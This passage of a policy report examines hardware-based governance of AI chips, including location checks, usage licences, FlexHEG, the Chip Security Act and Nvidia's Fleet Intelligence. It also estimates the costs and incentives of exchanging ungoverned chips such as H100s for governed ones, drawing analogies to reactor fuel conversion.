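4. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the owner sees the result.

The service runs the check once a day or whenever the owner asks. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not whether the GPU is training a language model or forecasting the weather.

A regulator who wanted to know what a chip was used for would need a record of its work. The chip could sign a record of which program it ran and how much computing it did, and an inspector could compare the records from a whole data centre with what the owner had declared. These records would provide evidence about training, but owners would have to reveal more, and the inspector would need confidence that no unreported chips had done part of the work.

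### Licences that expire

Location checks and signed reports only provide information, but a usage licence would restrict how much a chip can be used. In the version RAND examined, called offline licensing, the chip comes with permission for a certain amount of computing. Once the owner has used that amount, the chip stops or slows down until the owner enters a new licence signed by the authority. The owner can receive the licence as a file, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection.

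A smuggled chip could then be useful only until its licence ran out. The authority could end its use by refusing the next licence, without having to find the chip. But the authority would need a way to tell which chips deserved renewal, and an owner whose location check failed because of a network fault could lose the use of an expensive machine. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the subject, connects the two mechanisms. It suggests that regulators might eventually lock or throttle chips in restricted locations, once manufacturers have added the necessary controls.

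### Limits on linking chips together

Developers train the largest models for months on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. RAND's second mechanism, the "fixed set", would restrict this exchange. The manufacturer would assign each chip to a group, and chips could exchange data at full speed only within their group. The owner of a small group could still run existing models or train small ones, but could not combine many groups into one large training machine.

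This mechanism acts on quantity, which is what makes AI chips a concern. Its limit on fast connections will prevent less if developers learn to train large models over slow ones. It would also be awkward for cloud companies, which regularly rearrange their chips to suit different customers.

### FlexHEG

Each mechanism above has a fixed purpose, but the risks may change during the years a chip is in use. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the same hardware run different rules. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

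The design has two main parts. A small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and blocks work that breaks the rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both and responds if someone tries to open it. These rules might limit the size of a training run or require a report about it, and the parties to an agreement could update them. The designers want the guarantee processor's hardware and software to be open to inspection, so that owners and foreign governments could check that it does nothing else.

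FlexHEG could do most of what the simpler mechanisms do, but it needs the most new engineering. The guarantee processor has to keep up with a very fast chip and correctly identify what the chip is doing. The enclosure has to resist tampering by an owner who has the machine in his building for years, and it can't interfere with cooling or repairs.

| Mechanism | What it proves or prevents | Position in late 2026 |
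|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Proves that the chip is within a certain distance of a server | Demonstrated on the H100; Nvidia software estimates location |
| Signed integrity report | Proves that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | In use on Nvidia's two newest generations |
| Signed report on the work done | Would show what ran, or how much | Proposed for use by regulators |
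| Usage licence | Would stop or slow a chip without renewal | Proposed; a US lawmaker plans a bill for 2027 |
| Limit on linking chips | Would prevent fast connections outside a group | Proposed |
| FlexHEG | Would enforce rules that the parties can update | Design; apparently no commercial product |

Only the first two are close to "commercially available", in the sense that the reactor programme used the term for fuel. None has undergone testing and approval comparable to the irradiation tests and regulatory approval that qualified silicide fuel in 1988, because no regulator has yet decided what the equivalent test for chips should be.

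### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would have required exported AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says these might include export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software that authenticates the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

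The revised version is more flexible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes the main provisions. The Commerce Department would have one year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections at the customer's site. ZDNet Korea adds that the department could accept existing business practices and waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the department would also have to study further safeguards.

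The Act could therefore become law without making anyone build a governed chip, if the department decided that inspections were enough. Rehman fairly objects that periodic inspections give smugglers time to prepare, and says inspectors should arrive without warning. For an exchange, the Act's limited coverage matters more. The requirement applies only to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would apparently cover chips already installed abroad only when they next changed hands, and it would not cover chips in the United States at all.

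In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The semiconductor industry had opposed it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said its representatives never put it in writing. However, the company's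 own product suggests that at least a basic location check is feasible.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data centre operators monitor the health of all their GPUs. According to TechInformed, the software could also estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that Nvidia presented the software as a management tool that customers would install themselves, not as a "kill switch".

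The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is free and checks for overheating, faults and idle GPUs, so an honest owner has reasons unrelated to export controls to install it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The company was under considerable pressure when it made the announcement. Congress was questioning it about smuggling, and Foster had described its private assurances the month before.

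Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia also hasn't explained exactly how it will verify location during a government audit. The method matters because Fleet Intelligence has features of both inventory software, which failed on security in CSET's comparison, and signal-delay checks, which passed.

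The 100,000 monitored GPUs are also less than a quarter of the 450,000 that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. They belong to customers who agreed to be monitored, and a smuggler will not install the software. A compulsory tool can still help by drawing attention to chips that stop reporting, but only if someone has a list of the chips that should be reporting.

### Whether a governed chip does the same work

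A converted reactor had to run as safely as before, and conversion could only marginally reduce its performance or raise its costs. A location check should meet an equivalent standard for speed, since it exchanges only a few short messages. Nvidia says its own monitoring program has a low footprint, only reads data and never changes the server's settings. Reactor operators could compare the neutron flux at each irradiation position before and after conversion. Chip owners have no similar published comparison for chips with built-in governance mechanisms, though it would be easy to make one.

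A usage licence is more of a risk to reliability because a fault could stop a chip that its owner was using legitimately. Large training runs magnify small fault rates. Suppose that a licensing system wrongly locked one chip in 100,000 on any given day. A run on 10,000 chips for 30 days would then expect three interruptions:

10,000 × 30 ÷ 100,000 = 3

Engineers already design training runs to survive failures, so three more in a month might be tolerable. A fault in the licensing authority's system would be much worse, since it could stop every chip at once. Licences that last for months would reduce this danger but would also give a smuggler months of use.

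Privacy depends on how much the outside party learns. CNAS (2025) recommended location software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China while revealing little else. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data on power, temperature and how heavily each GPU is used. Its source code is public, so anyone can check what it collects, but a cloud company might not want its supplier to know how busy its machines are. Reporting what the chips are computing would be even more sensitive, because AI developers keep their training methods secret.

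Fear of remote shutdown is probably the greatest obstacle. China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia denied that they do, and experts told Reuters that manufacturers could add location checks without making chips less secure.

To reassure owners, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act forbids kill switches. The text it quotes provides only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This does not prohibit such mechanisms, and a later law could require them. In 2025, Foster planned a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters'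 *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now intends to propose in 2027 that every advanced chip verify its licence before it operates, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A foreign owner who accepts a location check today therefore has good reason to wonder whether the next firmware update will add further controls.

The reactor programme had a milder form of this problem. A supplier could refuse an operator's next load of LEU, and Chile wanted its own fuel plant partly for that reason. But nobody in Washington could switch off the fuel already in the core. A licensed chip would depend on someone else's permission throughout its life, and that permission might be harder to replace than fuel because another manufacturer could not issue it. Lawmakers want foreign customers to keep buying American chips despite such worries.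 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, Huizenga's 2025 version of the Act, begins with a declaration that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI systems.

### Whether it is less dangerous

LEU is safer than HEU because it contains a lower proportion of uranium-235, so it stays safer even if security fails or the operator becomes hostile. To turn it into HEU, a thief would need an enrichment plant, which few states have.

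A governed chip must keep all its computing power to pass the first test, so it is safer than an ordinary advanced chip only while its governance mechanism works. Anyone who disables the mechanism has an ordinary advanced chip. LEU fuel remains safer than HEU even if it is stolen, because it would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

A chip with only a location check keeps its full computing power when the check fails. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but would not disable those that smugglers had moved, as Infobae notes. The closest nuclear parallel is therefore HEU under international inspection, such as the reactor fuel that Iraq's government planned to divert, because inspectors could detect a diversion but not physically stop it.

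A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or might belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department responded with separate rules on remote access, which came into force in November 2026. Location checks can still be useful against smuggling, but a chip can pass every check while doing the work that the controls are meant to prevent.

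A usage licence or a limit on linking chips would be more like LEU, because it would make a diverted chip less useful. How much more depends on the adversary, as it did in Glaser's calculations for reactor fuel. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it.

One alternative to a stored key is to recognise each GPU by its hardware "fingerprint". In small-scale tests, this method identified up to 100 percent of the chips correctly, but nobody has yet shown that it works across a large data centre.

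The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software and firmware are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, which would need considerable further research. It argues that software and firmware controls would still deter large smuggling operations, because a smuggler would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. A few chips with broken controls would matter little, whereas a single theft of uranium could be enough for a weapon.

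The advantage depends on having to defeat the control separately on each chip. If that took an hour of skilled work, 10,000 chips would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person working full time. If the weakness were in shared software, one person might find it once and copy the workaround to every chip of the same model. LEU has no equivalent weakness, because each batch must be enriched separately. However, a manufacturer can fix a software flaw after the sale if owners install the update.

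An older or slower chip would be a closer counterpart to LEU, because its owner cannot unlock computing power that it doesn't have. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some H200 chips, which are one generation behind Blackwell. But few owners would trade a fast chip for a slow one, just as few reactor operators would have accepted a fuel that ruined their experiments. LEU could replace HEU without ruining experiments because engineers found room for more uranium in the fuel. A chip's computing power makes it both useful and a concern, so only a control can limit the harmful uses while preserving the others.

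### Governing the chips that owners already have

Many AI chips can receive at least some governance mechanisms through software, without being handed over as HEU had to be. Fleet Intelligence, for example, is a program that operators install on the server. It runs on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

Nvidia's service provides signed integrity reports only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so on older Hopper chips it offers less assurance that an answer comes from a particular, unaltered chip. This seems to be a limit of the service more than of the hardware, because Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated signed location checks on H100s, which are Hopper chips. Nvidia could perhaps extend its service to them. Fingerprinting might eventually help with chips that have no suitable key, if it works outside small tests.

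Companies can also add checks without waiting for Nvidia. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to prevent theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, and GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises location checks for exported AI hardware. An owner willing to prove where its chips are could do so with software instead of an expensive exchange.

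Licences and limits on linking chips are harder to add later, because they have to work even if the owner objects. An owner could decline the firmware update or try to restore the old version, and might succeed if the chip was designed without strong protection against this. Engineers could put existing chips in a sealed server with its own control module, like FlexHEG, but they would have to show that the owner could not simply take the chips out.

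Exchanging chips would therefore make most sense for controls that need new hardware, and for chips older than Hopper, which Fleet Intelligence does not support. Those older chips are also the least powerful. For Hopper and later chips, a government could first ask owners to install software, and would need to offer new chips only if it wanted a control that owners could not remove. No manufacturer appears to sell an AI chip with such a control yet.

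## What would lead chip owners to trade in what they hold

Reactor operators who converted gave up fuel they could not sell on an open market. AI chips can be sold or rented out by the hour, so anyone who wants owners to trade in ungoverned chips has to offer them more than they could get on the market.

### Published proposals

No one appears to have published a plan to give owners governed chips in exchange for ungoverned ones, but several researchers have proposed parts of such a plan.

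The closest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban the largest training runs and require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Governments would buy some chips outright. Other owners would keep ownership of theirs and might get cheap electricity in return for housing them there. Governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere.

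Scher and colleagues expect these payments to be very useful for finding and collecting clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country, and somewhat useful for clusters of about 1,000. They do not rely on the payments for clusters of 10,000 or more, which inspectors can usually monitor in place. The scheme is a buyback backed by law and does not give owners better chips.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025), two of FlexHEG's designers, propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, after which "some fraction" could be recalled and fitted with governance mechanisms. An owner would presumably get the same chips back with new controls. Aarne and Petrie give no terms for the recall, such as who would pay or how owners would manage without their chips in the meantime. They think recalling consumer graphics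 cards would probably be impractical.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on owners to replace their chips in the normal course of business. It compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals over several years. If all new AI chips had governance mechanisms, the ungoverned share would fall as owners bought new ones. The paper also suggests that development banks could subsidise governed chips for public health systems, farm advice and schools in poorer countries, but the recipients would not have to surrender anything.

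Other proposals offer access to new chips in return for accepting controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that new firmware could let some existing chips, probably including the H100, support usage licences within a year. Manufacturers might then be able to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of American policy proposals, would let companies export additional chips if the government had certified them as "High Security". Under both proposals, buyers could keep any ungoverned chips they already had.

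### What an owner has to weigh

An owner who is free to refuse will accept an exchange only if it leaves him at least as well off as before:

value of the governed chips + payment − cost of constraints − cost of switching ≥ value of the old chips

The old chips are worth what the owner would earn from them before selling them, plus the sale price. An institute that uses its own chips can estimate their value from the rent it would otherwise pay for the same computing power.

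Constraints cost the owner money if they deter customers, reveal business secrets or stop a chip by mistake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that many leading AI developers want to disconnect sensitive machines from outside networks for security. Those machines could not use a mechanism that had to contact a server every day. The paper also predicts that governance mechanisms will make chips more expensive because they require research, testing and extra components.

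Chip owners would lose computing time during the switch. Converted reactors could usually keep their old fuel channels, but new generations of chips often need new servers and cooling.

Pressure lowers the value of keeping old chips. If an owner who keeps them can't buy new ones, he loses business, so a sponsor can pay him less to trade them in. During a shortage, new chips can also be worth more to an owner than their price, because money alone may not get them any sooner.

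### Exchanging 1,000 H100s

Suppose a government offers to replace an owner's 1,000 H100s with governed chips that perform as well as Nvidia's B200, a newer Blackwell model. Their rents give a rough idea of how many the owner would need for the same throughput, meaning the amount of work the chips do in a given time. On 7 September 2026 an H100 cost $3.28 an hour and a B200 $6.75 on the trading platform Ornn, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. If rents are proportional to throughput, the owner needs fewer than half as many new chips:

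1,000 × 3.28 ÷ 6.75 = 486

Rents also depend on supply and on features such as memory, so this is only an estimate. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports August prices from another data company, Silicon Data, and using those prices gives between 517 and 545 chips.

An H100 uses 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues. If a B200 uses 1,000 watts, the exchange saves 214 kilowatts before cooling:

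1,000 × 0.7 − 486 × 1.0 = 214

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity saving is worth about $190,000 a year. The 1,000 H100s would earn $28.7 million a year if customers rented all of them continuously at Ornn's price, so the saving is less than 1 percent of that. It is worth more in a data centre that cannot get a larger power supply, because the owner could use the spare power to run more chips.

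Estimates of what a used H100 is worth vary widely. CloudZero, which sells software for managing computing costs, gives a range of $25,000 to $35,000, and about $31,000 for a new one. Harrison, who works for a company that resells used equipment, gives $15,000 to $20,000 in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that the published figures are not based on records of completed sales. On these estimates, an owner trading in 1,000 H100s would give up chips worth between $15 million and $35 million.

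The sponsor's cost depends on the price of a new chip. If purchase prices followed rents, a B200 would cost about twice as much as a new H100:

$31,000 × 6.75 ÷ 3.28 = about $64,000

The table uses this price for the governed chips. It compares an exchange for equal throughput, an exchange for equal power use (700 new chips), and a one-for-one swap. The last row shows the price of the new chips minus the resale value of the old ones.

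| | Equal throughput | Equal power | One for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 486 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Throughput compared with before | the same | +44% | +106% |
| Change in power | −214 kW | none | +300 kW |
| Resale value surrendered | $15–35 million | $15–35 million | $15–35 million |
| Cost to the sponsor | $31 million | $45 million | $64 million |
| Owner's gain before constraints and switching | −$4 million to +$16 million | +$10 million to +$30 million | +$29 million to +$49 million |

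The owner can gain from an equal-throughput exchange because new chips should last longer than the old ones, but the gain is small. If used H100s sell for $25,000 each, the owner gains $6 million. Shutting down all 1,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $1.1 million in rent. If customers then paid 10 percent less because they disliked the governance mechanism, the owner would lose $2.9 million a year, which would wipe out the rest of the gain in less than two years.

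A one-for-one swap leaves much more room for such losses, but it costs the sponsor twice as much and needs another 300 kilowatts of power. The offer of 700 chips looks like the best compromise because it fits the existing power supply and leaves the owner with a gain even at the highest resale estimate.

These costs exclude new servers. CloudZero puts the price of a complete system with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000, up to 29 percent more than eight separate chips. If B200 systems carried a similar premium, the one-for-one swap could cost about $82 million. A sponsor could recover some of its costs by running the old chips in a monitored facility, as Scher and colleagues propose, but not if it destroyed the chips.

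Even the cheapest version would be expensive compared with the reactor programme, which spent $139 million in its first 26 years. Without adjusting for inflation, that would pay to exchange about 4,500 H100s.

### The price of old chips in a shortage

In 2025 there was good reason to expect old chips to become cheap. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that each new generation, arriving every 12 to 18 months, lowers the market price of earlier ones. The new chips also do more work per watt. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to fall considerably as Blackwell chips became common.

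Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January 2026 and H200 rents 160 percent. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Companies that could not get enough new chips had apparently turned to older ones.

Brannin McBee, a co-founder of the cloud company CoreWeave, told PC Gamer that demand came largely from inference, or running finished models, which often does not need the newest chips. CoreWeave rents out older chips, so he has an interest in saying this, but rental prices support his claim. Owners can also sell more easily since Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Owners may also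 have a use for idle chips. Fortune (2025) describes a research note on networks that combine unused chips in homes, offices and universities.

Rents are volatile, and measures of them differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower rate, an H100 in constant use would earn about $24,000 a year before expenses. That is more than Harrison's estimate for the whole chip, so her figures probably understate the value of a chip that already has a paying customer.

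If the supply of chips caught up with demand, a sponsor could buy old chips more cheaply. But owners could also more easily buy new chips elsewhere, so an offer of new chips would be less attractive and a threat to withhold them less effective.

### What could replace the need to refuel

The operator of the HFR reactor at Petten needed fresh fuel every year, which gave the United States repeated chances to set conditions. A chip needs only electricity to keep running, so its owner is more like the operators of the small Chinese-built reactors, such as Ghana's, who rarely needed fuel and converted in return for a single new core. But those operators could not rent out their old cores or sell them on an open market, so a new core could be enough for them. Chip owners can do both, and would expect compensation for lost income as well as a replacement chip.

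However, chips do become outdated. Companies often spread the cost of a chip over six years, and those that compete to offer the newest models buy replacements sooner. Suppliers can therefore put some pressure on owners who want to expand, but very little on owners who are satisfied with what they have.

**Access to new chips** is probably a supplier's strongest leverage over chip owners. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the rental capacity coming online until August or September 2026. Nvidia could enforce its new Fleet Intelligence requirement by refusing the next order from a cloud company that did not comply. In principle, it could also demand the return of ungoverned chips.

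Nvidia has commercial reasons not to require customers to surrender their old chips. Webull's *Nvidia Wants Customers to Buy New AI Chips* describes how the company is trying to sell its latest chips while assuring customers that the old ones will keep their value, advertising them as "rentable, durable and financeable". A surrender requirement would undermine that assurance, and buyers could turn to AMD or another manufacturer, much as FRM II's operator avoided American conditions by buying Russian uranium. The requirement would therefore work better if it applied to every supplier.

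**Export licences** could require buyers abroad to trade in their chips, much as the Schumer Amendment made exports of HEU depend on a promise to convert. The US government has repeatedly considered attaching conditions to chip sales. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that limited how much computing power companies and countries could buy and made approval easier for vetted data centres. The government withdrew it in May. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In March 2026, according to Fudan University, news reports revealed a plan to base licensing on how much computing power a buyer wanted. The government withdrew that plan before issuing it.

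None of these measures appears to have required buyers to give up old chips. The measures have also been short-lived, which is a problem because an owner who gives up chips today needs to trust that the government will still allow the promised sales in a few years. By contrast, the Schumer conditions, which Congress wrote into law, have lasted for more than thirty years. Export licences also have no effect on American owners who keep their chips in the United States.

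**Software support** gives weaker leverage over owners. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would freeze support for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, three chip generations that predate the A100 (TechPowerUp, 2025), but those chips can still run existing software. A manufacturer could end support for ungoverned H100s much earlier in their life, but this would hurt honest customers and make future buyers wary. Scher and colleagues suggest combining location tracking with important security updates, though they acknowledge that owners could decline the updates.

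**Warranties** matter most to owners who cannot easily repair or replace a failed chip. A manufacturer could honor warranties only on chips that run governance firmware, but this would give owners no reason to keep running it after the warranty expired. Owners with many chips could also go without a warranty and keep some spares.

A government could go further and restrict the use of ungoverned chips by law. If lawmakers applied Bill Foster's planned licence requirement to chips already in use, those that could not check a licence would lose most of their value for legal use, and owners would accept a much smaller payment to trade them in. But Congress would probably face demands for compensation. The 1986 rule for American reactors required operators to convert only if the government paid for it.

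### How the answer differs between owners

**Cloud companies** have a lot to lose from an exchange because they earn rent on their chips. Those that want more new chips are the easiest to influence. A one-for-one swap might persuade them, especially if it came with earlier delivery, but an offer that only matched their current chips' total throughput probably would not while rents are high. A company that borrowed to buy its chips may need its lenders to agree, since the chips may be collateral.

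The terms a company would accept depend on its existing contracts. According to UDN, customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than the market rate, and cloud companies can probably charge more when those contracts end. An owner whose contract is about to end would want compensation for that expected increase. An owner whose contract has years left would need to keep serving the customer during the exchange.

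The largest cloud companies probably do not need to exchange their chips at first, because inspectors can monitor their sites and many of their chips can already run location software.

**Research institutes** are more promising. Many use their chips for their own work and would not lose rental income. An institute with 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues price at about $500,000, could gain from newer chips that do more work with the same electricity. Such an institute resembles the American universities that were willing to convert their reactors if the government paid. The sponsor would probably have to pay for the servers and installation too. Otherwise, an institute with a small equipment budget might have to decline even a free chip, much as Jamaica's reactor operator could not afford LEU.

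Privacy is likely to be less of an obstacle for institutes that publish their work than for companies with secret training methods. Some institutes, however, do confidential medical or military research and would need a mechanism that reveals very little. Institutes also hold fewer chips than the large cloud companies, so even a successful programme among them would reach only a small share of all AI chips.

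**Foreign governments** would judge the offer partly by who controls the checks on their chips. A government might accept location checks in return for more American chips, but it might also want a say in how the checks work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union could verify chips and settle disputes, so that countries receiving subsidised chips would not depend entirely on foreign inspectors. Mexico had a similar concern when it asked the IAEA to act as intermediary in its reactor conversion.

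China is much less likely to accept an American offer because it worries about backdoors. When President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. If China may refuse even ordinary American chips, it has less reason still to trade in chips it already has for ones that Washington could shut down.

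Aarne and Petrie describe a design that rival countries might trust more, in which each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Several nested enclosures could protect the equipment in the same way. They suggest that this redundancy might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Even with such a design, neither government would want to surrender its ungoverned chips unless the other did the same, so an exchange between rivals would need a treaty more than a generous price.

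**Holders of smuggled chips** are the least likely to accept a trade. They would have to identify themselves, and a governed chip would then report its location to the authorities they have been avoiding. Their old chips are also worth more to them than the ordinary market price, because they can't legally buy replacements. Threats to withhold new chips or warranties would have little effect on someone who already buys through smugglers. According to Transformer, some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 GPUs and go straight into a data centre, whose owner would be giving up a working business.

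A government could offer cash and a promise not to prosecute, which might attract small resellers with unsold stock or a company that bought smuggled chips without knowing it. A large buyer in China would gain little from an American amnesty because American authorities probably cannot reach it. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on other methods for these chips, including undercover operations, informants and monitoring of the repair trade.

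## Whether a chip exchange would reduce the dangerous stock

An owner who hands over 1,000 ungoverned chips and installs governed ones has completed an exchange, but the risk may be the same as before. The owner may have kept another 500 chips in a different building, or may buy more next month from a manufacturer outside the scheme. For an exchange to reduce risk, these conditions have to hold, at least roughly:

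1. Somebody might otherwise have misused the surrendered chips.
2. The owner surrenders everything, and others can check this.
3. The recipient destroys the old chips or keeps them under control.
4. The owner cannot buy more ungoverned chips.
5. The new chips do not add more dangerous capacity than the old ones took away.

The reactor programme had to meet similar conditions, but it dealt with a small number of reactors, and hardly anyone was building new ones that used HEU.

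### The size of the stock

The American programme had about 200 reactors on its list in 2014. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. That is about 100,000 chips for every reactor.

New chips do far more work than old ones, so Epoch also measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100. The table shows Epoch's estimates. The figure for chips in operation comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and allows for the months it takes to install new chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) reports the figure for Chinese companies, and the forecasts for 2026 come from Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

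| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped worldwide by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| In operation at the end of 2025 | – | 12–16 million |
| Held by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | – | 1.16 million |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

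Nvidia's output for 2026 alone exceeds everything the five designers had shipped by the end of 2025. If a sponsor had collected every ungoverned chip at that point and Nvidia had kept selling ungoverned ones, new sales would have restored the old capacity in less than eleven months.

An exchange of any realistic size would be much smaller. Replacing 1,000 H100s with governed chips of equal throughput would cost about $31 million. At that rate, removing 1 percent of the 2025 stock, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, would cost about $6.2 billion, and Nvidia produces that much capacity in a little over three days.

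### Whether the right owners would take part

A few dozen AI chips are much less dangerous than a small stock of HEU, so to reduce the danger, an exchange would have to include owners of large clusters or owners whose chips might end up in one.

Most of the largest clusters belong to companies that governments can already find. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar split in its dataset, with 75 percent of supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The US government could regulate the chips on its own territory without buying them.

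Research institutes with few chips are the most likely to accept an exchange, and holders of smuggled chips are the least likely. A defender of the exchange could reply that harmless owners may later sell their chips to smugglers, and that buying those chips first would reduce the supply.

So far, smugglers seem to have relied mainly on new chips. Epoch AI lists cases of alleged diversion that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case depended on a market for used chips. That market could become more important if governments made new chips harder to smuggle, and the case for an exchange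 would then be stronger.

The company that owns a chip is also not always the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. A developer that wanted to avoid controls could do the same, and switch providers when its current one exchanged its chips.

The most useful participants would probably be cloud companies outside the United States with thousands or tens of thousands of chips. They hold enough chips for an exchange to reduce the stock meaningfully, and smugglers have allegedly used such companies. But they would expect much more in return than a university would.

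### How to check a surrender

A sponsor could start with serial numbers. The manufacturer would list the chips it had shipped, and the owner would declare which ones it held. When the chips arrived, technicians would read each number and run a short test, so that an owner could not hand in broken chips and keep the working ones. Because anyone can replace a label, they would also check a signed message from each chip that has a stored key. Inspectors would then visit the owner's buildings to look for undeclared chips.

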